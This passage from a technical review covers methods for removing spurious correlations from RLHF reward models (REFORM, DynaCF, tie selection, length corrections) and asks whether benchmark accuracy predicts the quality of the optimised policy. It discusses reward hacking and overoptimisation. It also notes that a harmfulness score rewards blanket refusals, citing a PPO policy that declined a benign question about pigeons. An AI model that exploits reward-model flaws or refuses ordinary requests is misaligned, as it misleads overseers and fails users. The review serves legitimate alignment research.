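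The gain depended on when and how often the sensitivities were measured. When they were computed once before training, the smaller model scored 66.4%, worse than with ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and the full gain required frequent updates. Before training, the reward model has not yet learned which features to rely on, so its sensitivities are a poor guide to which pairs will mislead it later.

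One weakness of the formula is that it uses the absolute change in the margin, so doubling all of a model's scores would double every measured change. Margins usually grow during training, so pairs can lose weight even if the model's reliance on formatting has not increased. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the reward models, so DynaCF's effect on a policy is unknown.

### Choosing the ties with the most effect

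A tie affects training only if the current model scores its two responses differently. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues use this to pick a few useful ties from a large pool. They study DPO, where a tie's margin m is the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses. In a log-linear policy, the tie pushes against the spurious weights with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 at m = 0, 0.46 at m = 1 and 0.96 at m = 4.

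Direction matters as well as strength. A tie may push against one spurious feature and, because features correlate, increase the policy's overall reliance on the others. Calculating this exactly requires the curvature of the loss and knowledge of the spurious features, which developers rarely have. Moya and colleagues therefore derive a rule that uses only margins. If the differences between tied responses follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

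m · tanh(m/2).

A tie with a margin of 2 is therefore worth about 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1. The sign of the margin doesn't matter, so the rule is to take the ties with the largest absolute margins. The derivation assumes that the ties have little total weight in training.

A developer first trains a policy on the ordinary pairs, computes the margin of every candidate tie, then trains a new policy on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. Moya and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a new version of their hotel task. They used 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties, which they made by replacing seven irrelevant details in a hotel's profile with those of another hotel. In a second task, the safe response was always preferred and usually contained more blue diamond emojis, and they made the ties by removing the emojis.

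| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

On hotels, training with 300 selected ties worked better than training with 750 random ones when the correlation was reversed. A policy that had learned to prefer unattractive lobbies and old buildings would also do well under reversal, so the test with the correlation removed is an important check. Accuracy with the original correlation stayed at about 98% on hotels but fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis when all the ties were included.

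Continuing to train the existing policy worked less well than starting again. After training on all the ties, the policy reached only 80.2% on reversed hotels, and its preferences between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details became slightly stronger on average. A developer who wants to use ties to correct a finished model may therefore have to repeat the preference training.

Both tasks have spurious features that a program can change without affecting quality. With ordinary text, some candidate pairs will not be true ties. If an edit has damaged one response, a good model will correctly give the pair a large margin, so the selection rule will favour that pair. Training on it as a tie would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

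RRM's ties are easier to make, but Moya and colleagues' theory does not cover them. Two responses written for other prompts usually differ in content as well as style, so training on them also affects the core weights.

### Searching for responses the reward model misjudges

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to find responses that it misjudges. The new training pairs are therefore specific to that model, and nobody has to name a spurious feature in advance.

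The search begins with the 5% of training pairs that have the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model ranks these pairs most confidently, and earlier work found that they strongly influence what it learns. For each pair, REFORM generates a good response that the reward model underrates. A policy that has learned the preferences proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the partial response with each one added. REFORM then samples one token, favouring those that are likely under the policy and lead to a low score, and repeats the process until the response is complete. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the likelihood term, but the code favours likely tokens.) The scores are only approximate because the reward model was trained on complete responses.

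REFORM also generates bad responses that the reward model overrates. It uses a policy trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and steers generation towards responses that the reward model scores highly. It keeps a good response only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad response only if it scores above the original chosen one. REFORM then adds these responses to the training data with the correct labels and trains a new reward model from scratch.

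In one example from the paper, a user wants to put something in another person's shampoo as a prank. A refusal full of spelling mistakes scored −3.6, while the original rejected response, which recommended dirt or cat litter, scored 0.7. In another example, misspelled instructions for stealing personal data scored 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the original chosen response.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random rewording and with a method that asks a language model to change named attributes. Those two methods found bad responses that the reward model scored too high, but rarely found good responses that it scored too low. REFORM found both kinds, though it missed some of the overrated ones. It missed fewer when the policy could propose ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

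They used two datasets about helpful and harmless answers and built the main reward models on Mistral 7B.

| | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Training pairs with REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Training pairs with RRM | 340,296 | 591,256 |
| Accuracy on unaltered test pairs, original | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy on unaltered test pairs, REFORM | 62.69% | 67.01% |

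REFORM adds 10% to the data, because each selected pair can produce two new ones. The totals equal exactly two new pairs per selected pair, which would mean that no attempt failed. Either almost every attempt succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the overrated responses that the search missed, or the totals include responses that the filter should have removed. In both cases, REFORM needs only about a seventh as many training pairs as RRM.

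The loss of accuracy on unaltered pairs is small but uncertain. Each test set has 512 pairs, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is about two points. The difference is three test pairs on HH and about nine on PKU. These results are compatible with no loss and, on PKU, with a loss of several points. Reporting how often the two models disagreed on the same pairs would have given a more precise comparison.

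Retraining from the beginning was necessary here too. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing PKU reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's internal state raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

### How robust the REFORM reward models were

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model alter the preferred responses in the test pairs by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or capitalising or misspelling harmful words. They then measured how much less often the reward model scored the altered response above the original rejected one. On average, this accuracy fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, for both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The results for capitalisation were slightly weaker.

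This test cannot detect overcorrection. It checks whether an altered preferred response still wins, so a reward model that gives a bonus for padding would do very well. In one published example, padding lowered a response's score from 4.6 to −15.4 under the original reward model, but under REFORM it apparently raised the score from 3.8 to 4.5 (the column heading is ambiguous). In another example, repeating words such as "cyberattack" apparently raised the score from 3.4 to 8.8. The test counts both as successes, but an optimiser could exploit these increases. Two examples do not establish a pattern. Altering the rejected responses too would show whether there is one.

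The published examples also show that the alterations changed the user's question along with the response. The test therefore compares scores for two different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not make those scores comparable. Some of the measured fragility may be sensitivity to an unusual question.

Other examples suggest that REFORM did remove some spurious correlations. The original reward model scored a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" at −19.6, presumably because of the topic, while the repaired model scored it at 6.1. The score for instructions for robbing a petrol station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8, but remained negative.

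### What happened to policies trained with REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang used the repaired reward model for best-of-N sampling and PPO, and to label the pairs for DPO. They had Gemini rate the harmfulness of the final answers from 1 to 5, and measured readability by the answers' perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model.

| Method | Datasets | Harmfulness | Readability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
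| Best-of-16 | PKU | Slightly lower | Similar | Not reported |
| PPO | PKU | Slightly lower | Similar | More varied wording, less varied meaning |
| DPO | PKU and HH | Slightly lower | Similar | Slightly lower in wording and meaning |

The harmfulness scale does not measure whether an answer is useful. A clear refusal gets the best possible score, so a policy that clearly refused every request would score perfectly. In one PPO example, a user asked how to formulate a policy for reducing a pigeon population, and the model replied only that it might not be allowed to answer directly. Rating helpfulness separately on harmless questions would show whether the improvement came from better judgement or from more caution.

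Pathmanathan and Huang argue that optimising against a reward model that tolerates misspelled and repetitive text does not produce such text as long as the starting policy rarely writes it. Their reason is that every method keeps the policy close to its starting point. The argument is strongest for best-of-16 and weaker for PPO, which can move much further from the starting policy. Their PPO run stopped early, so it does not show what would happen under longer optimisation.

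*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) independently supports the general approach. It also adds adversarial examples to the training data, and reports that the resulting reward models are harder to exploit and lead to better policies after RLHF. It found RRM's pairs from other prompts effective too.

### Patterns that the new pairs introduce

Any method that generates text may add patterns of its own to the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, retraining to remove several biases strengthened a reward model's preference for lists. They also found that less than 1% of the training pairs was enough to create such a preference. A few thousand rewritten responses with a recognisable style could easily create a preference for that style.

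The risk depends on how often the generated response wins. In Kim and colleagues' illustration, the edited response loses both of the new pairs, so a reward model could fit them by penalising the editor's style. Adding pairs in which a lengthened version of B beats A would help balance this. In Crome, rewritten responses appear on both sides, since improved versions win and worsened versions lose. Crome also includes ties between rewritten and original responses, which discourage the reward model from using the difference in style.

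REFORM is balanced in a similar way. Its garbled good responses win and its garbled bad responses lose, so spelling mistakes should not predict the winner if there are equally many of both. But overrated bad responses are harder to find, and if they are outnumbered after filtering, the training data would reward bad spelling. RRM avoids the problem of a generator's style because it reuses existing responses.

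Each of these methods can correct only the failures that its new pairs represent. DynaCF is limited to what its rewriting rules can change, and Selective Tie Learning to features that developers can identify and alter. REFORM can discover unexpected failures, but only those that the policies can reach through their five most likely tokens. It also searches for errors in the original reward model, and the retrained model may make different ones. Further rounds of search could find some of these. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest having people label the generated responses, which would catch wrong labels but not failures that the search missed.

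## What robustness costs in accuracy, and what accuracy predicts

REFORM's retrained reward models ranked slightly fewer ordinary test pairs correctly than the original ones did. Such a loss can occur because the reward model has stopped using a spurious feature that still predicts the labels of the test pairs, so it isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 held-out pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 30. One reward model scores quality imperfectly and adds a bonus for length. It ranks 90% of the first group correctly and 40% of the second. Another model's scores don't depend on length, and it ranks 70% of each group correctly. The table shows how many pairs each model ranks correctly on this test set and on two others with a different mix of the two groups.

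| Pairs in which the longer / shorter answer is better | Model that rewards length | Model that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 63 + 12 = 75 | 49 + 21 = 70 |
| 50 / 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 35 + 35 = 70 |
| 30 / 70 | 27 + 28 = 55 | 21 + 49 = 70 |

The model that ignores length scores five points lower on the original test set, but it scores higher whenever the longer answer is better in fewer than 60% of pairs. Wrong labels can also hide an improvement. If annotators mistakenly chose the longer answer in 6 of the 30 pairs where the shorter one was better, a perfect reward model would score only 94%, and a model that had learned the annotators' bias toward longer answers could score higher.

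Total accuracy doesn't show whether a drop comes from removing the length bonus or from damaging the model. A repair that damaged the first model could also leave it with 70 correct pairs, but it would probably cause errors in both groups. Removing the length bonus lowers the number of correct pairs from 63 to 49 in the first group and raises it from 12 to 21 in the second. A developer therefore needs the accuracy for each group. If the groups are equally difficult and the repaired model does much better when the shorter answer is right, it has probably started to penalise length.

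Some training methods make this trade deliberately. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, minimise the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. In each batch, their algorithm gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest current loss. If these are mostly pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the reward model learns as if the data contained more of them. In their experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets improved on average, and markedly on some tasks such as reasoning. The method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature, but it may also give extra weight to mislabelled pairs, because they have a high loss too.

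### Length corrections that lowered accuracy

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured both groups for reward models built on Vicuna-7B and trained on WebGPT. They compared an ordinary reward model with two existing length corrections. One balances the training data, and the other, ODIN, separates length from quality inside the reward model. They argue that both corrections go too far, because some prompts call for a longer answer. For example, a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old needs a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic taste spicy.

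Their own method, ALBM, produces a quality score q, a length score ℓ and a weight w that depends only on the prompt:

reward = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Training discourages correlation between q and length and encourages it between ℓ and length. The model can then weight length more heavily on some prompts than on others.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failure rate, "length-sensitive" pairs | Failure rate, "length-neutral" pairs |
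|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues identified the "length-sensitive" pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, without examining the prompts. These are evidently the pairs in which the annotators chose the longer response, so any model that stops rewarding length will fail on more of them. In the count above, the two older corrections more than doubled the failure rate on these pairs, but this does not show that the prompts called for long responses.

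Giving the two groups equal weight removes the advantage of a model that prefers the longer response. The accuracies are then 58.2% for the ordinary model, 59.2% for balanced data, 57.9% for ODIN and 61.5% for ALBM. The loss from balancing becomes a gain of 1.0 point, and ODIN's loss shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.3. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy therefore came from the mix of test pairs. ALBM is still the most accurate, which is some evidence that the right weight on length depends on the prompt.

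Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The balanced-data policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the ALBM policy won 37% and lost 28%. Answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 125 with balanced data, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM.

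Balancing the data probably overcorrected, because it made the answers much shorter than the starting policy's 198 tokens. Among the three corrected policies, the win rate rises with length, and GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers simply because they were longer. But length can't fully explain the win rates, because the starting policy gave longer answers than the balanced-data policy and still lost to the ordinary policy more often.

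### The repairs side by side

The table compares the main fixes. The studies used different models, data and measures of robustness, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Repair | Robustness | Ordinary accuracy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Selects fewer answers that contain a planted phrase | RewardBench: 80.6% → 84.2% | Best-of-64, length-adjusted win rate: 40.5% → 62.8% |
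| Crome | Loses 19.8% of its accuracy on altered pairs (RRM loses 21.5%) | RewardBench: 81.2% → 87.8% | Best-of-32: won 44.8%, lost 21.9% |
| REFORM | Smaller losses than ordinary training when responses are altered | Held-out pairs: 63.3% → 62.7% and 68.8% → 67.0% | Slightly less harmful answers with best-of-16, PPO and DPO |
| DynaCF | Hard RM-Bench pairs: 41.3% → 50.0% | Easy RM-Bench pairs: almost unchanged | — |
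| Selective Tie Learning (hotels, 500 ties) | Correlation reversed: 30.5% → 92.1% | Correlation intact: stays at about 98% | The figures already describe the DPO policy |
| DIAL | New food categories: 32% → 56% | — | — |
| Length counterfactuals (Kim and colleagues) | Less length bias | — | More concise answers |
| Length term in DPO | Answers about half as long | — | Higher win rate |
| Balanced data | Length-neutral pairs: 35.8% → 62.8% | Held-out pairs: 62.2% → 59.1% | PPO: won 25%, lost 45% |
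| ODIN | Length-neutral pairs: 35.8% → 60.9% | Held-out pairs: 62.2% → 57.9% | PPO: won 28%, lost 31% |
| ALBM | Length-neutral pairs: 35.8% → 53.4% | Held-out pairs: 62.2% → 63.2% | PPO: won 37%, lost 28% |

Only REFORM, Selective Tie Learning and the last three rows have figures for test data from the same distribution as the training data. RewardBench comes from other sources, so RRM and Crome could have gained accuracy there while losing some on pairs like those they were trained on. In the rows that allow this comparison, the change in accuracy ranges from a gain of one point to a loss of 4.3 points. Balanced data and ODIN lost accuracy and led to worse policies as judged by GPT-4o, while REFORM may have lost a little accuracy and led to slightly less harmful answers. There are too few cases, and their measures differ too much, to show how much accuracy is generally lost for a given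 gain in robustness.

### Accuracy as a guide to the optimised policy

A loss of accuracy would matter less if accuracy were a poor predictor of the optimised policy's performance. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined whether benchmark accuracy predicts that performance, and later papers cite them for the gap between the two.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the relation on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused requests from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. In the sixth part, each prompt has several equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The score for this part depends partly on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers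 exceeds the spread of rewards among the right ones. A large bonus for a spurious feature would widen that spread.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. Each reward model's average result across these benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. They sampled all the candidate answers from one fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger policies gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter much. The correlation could therefore be lower for a strong policy.

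They also trained the same policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The table groups the reward models by how they were made and gives the range of scores in each group. The PPO column shows the average score across nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the same benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
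| The same, but deliberately poor (reversed labels) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and gave the best results with best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy with PPO. The policy was a Tulu 3 model, which has the same base model as Llama 3.1 Instruct, so a shared base model was not enough for PPO to work well. PPO worked better when the reward model was also built on Tulu 3 and trained on prompts similar to the policy's. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched models with a weaker KL penalty.

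Within the first group, the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 differed by 19 points, but their PPO results differed by only 1.2 points and had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy (−0.26). Over all 17 models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst model. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a bad reward model, but not the best one for PPO.

A plausible reason for the difference between the two methods is that the reward model mostly scores familiar text in best-of-16, whereas PPO can move the policy much further away from it. PPO's speed also depends on reward variance, which accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style. It is unclear whether this caused the poor PPO results.

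The experiment may also understate the harm from overoptimisation. Each PPO score comes from the best intermediate version of the policy, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated looks the same as one that stayed good.

Tests that resemble the intended use more closely may predict its results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Scores on this benchmark tracked the results of best-of-N and PPO on personalised questions better than scores on earlier benchmarks did. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict policy performance better than average scores do. This is plausible, because an optimiser can exploit a weakness that hardly affects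 the average.

### Checking the reasons as well as the label

A generative reward model writes out a judgement before choosing a response, so its stated reasons can be checked. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked these reasons after two such judges with nearly equal accuracy had opposite effects on a policy. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, Qwen3-14B chose the right response in 74.1% of pairs and RRM-32B in 74.7%. (RRM-32B is a "reward reasoning model", unrelated to the RRM in the table of repairs.) They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

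Lai and colleagues call a judgement spuriously correct if it picks the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge prefers the kinder of two answers because it has bullet points. To detect such cases, they had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. Their fidelity score, the share of all pairs in which both the label and the reasons are right, was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

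They also used the check in training. Standard training rewards a judge for the right label, while R-Align also requires its reasons to match the reference. An open model checks the match in place of Gemini. The table shows results on HelpSteer3. Its last column gives the policy's average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
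|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

For the larger judge, training on labels alone raised accuracy but lowered the fidelity score. R-Align raised both and led to the best policy, so checking the reasons did not visibly reduce ordinary accuracy.

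Lai and colleagues report that the policy's average correlates at 0.366 with label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.947 with the fidelity score, which checks a judge's reasons. The contrast is similar on two other benchmarks. These correlations appear to rest on seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, and most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the fidelity score still predicts the policy's average better than label accuracy does, but by much less. The figures in the table then give correlations of 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for label accuracy on HelpSteer3. On the other two benchmarks, the fidelity score correlates at 0.81 and 0.92, and label accuracy at about 0.65.

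With seven data points, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.947 is about 0.68 to 0.99, and for the correlation of 0.366 it is −0.53 to 0.88. Both intervals are too narrow, because six of the seven judges are versions of two models. The fidelity score also partly measures agreement with Gemini, and the reasons a judge writes down may differ from what determined its choice. This check doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which gives only a number and no written reasons.

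### Accuracy after the correlation has changed

When a reward model outputs only a number, people can instead give reasons for their preferences during training. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In one task, the robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red in the training data. A preference between two attempts doesn't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "the cube is larger" does.

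Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each attempt as a vector φ and the reason as a vector ψ from a language model. It splits φ into a part along ψ,

(φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) · ψ,

and a remainder at right angles to it. Training requires the part along ψ to explain the preference. In the stricter version, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both scores, so that colour cannot decide the comparison.

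When the models learned two tasks together, the ordinarily trained model ranked 95.3% of cube-picking pairs correctly with the original colours and 60.0% with the colours swapped. The stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 99.3% and 82.0%. Both models were accurate on familiar pairs, so those pairs alone would not have shown how much the ordinary model relied on colour. In a similar comparison, ReCouPLe still reached 78.3% on swapped colours when only a quarter of the training pairs came with a reason.

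In a second set of tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.924 between accuracy under shift and the success of the trained robot. The experiment compared four training methods on one new task with three random seeds, so the correlation is based on at most 12 points. If it was calculated from the four methods' averages, its 95% interval would include zero. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that such accuracy reliably detects whether a reward model has learned the right features. They also report a mean rank correlation of 0.933, which three rankings of four methods would produce if two were perfect and the third had two neighbours swapped.

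Accuracy under shift is probably still a better guide than accuracy on familiar pairs, because it tests whether the reward model depends on the correlation. But it covers only the shifts the experimenter chooses. Swapping colours won't reveal that a reward model relies on the cube's position, and an optimiser may produce a shift that nobody thought to test.

### Why low average error is not enough

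*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its data distribution but leads to a policy with high regret, one that performs far worse than the best achievable policy. The main cause is distribution shift during optimisation.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers has a true reward of −2 but a score of 8, and all other answers correctly score 0. The average error is 0.01, and 99.8% of random pairs contain no misjudged answer. But at β = 1, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective gives one of the misjudged answers 75% of the time.

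Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. In the example, an average error of at most 0.0001 would mean that the bad answers score at most 0.1 points too high, and the optimal policy would almost never give them. But a kind of answer that appears once in ten million could still score 1,000 points too high without raising the average error above 0.0001. The required error therefore depends on how rarely the least common answers appear in the data. They also prove that for any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. Similar problems persist under regularisation, including the kind that developers use in RLHF.

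No accuracy threshold on a fixed test set can therefore certify a reward model for every policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger limit for repairs, which is that scores on the audit distribution cannot distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias to another feature. They also prove that measuring the true reward and several features on the policy-induced distribution is enough to tell the two apart.

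The recommended test of a repaired reward model is to optimise against both it and the original from at least two reference policies, using best-of-N or training. The developer then compares the answers for correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and reports the results alongside the usual accuracy. The repair has succeeded if the answers improve without a change in the spurious features it did not target.

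The experiments above suggest reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the feature agrees with the label and pairs in which it disagrees. This would show whether accuracy fell because the reward model stopped relying on the feature. Results at several strengths of optimisation would reveal a decline that is hidden when only the best checkpoint is reported. The quality judgements also need to come from people, checkable answers or a judge without the bias in question. Otherwise, the test will reward the same mistake as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none reported with the evidence needed to certify success.
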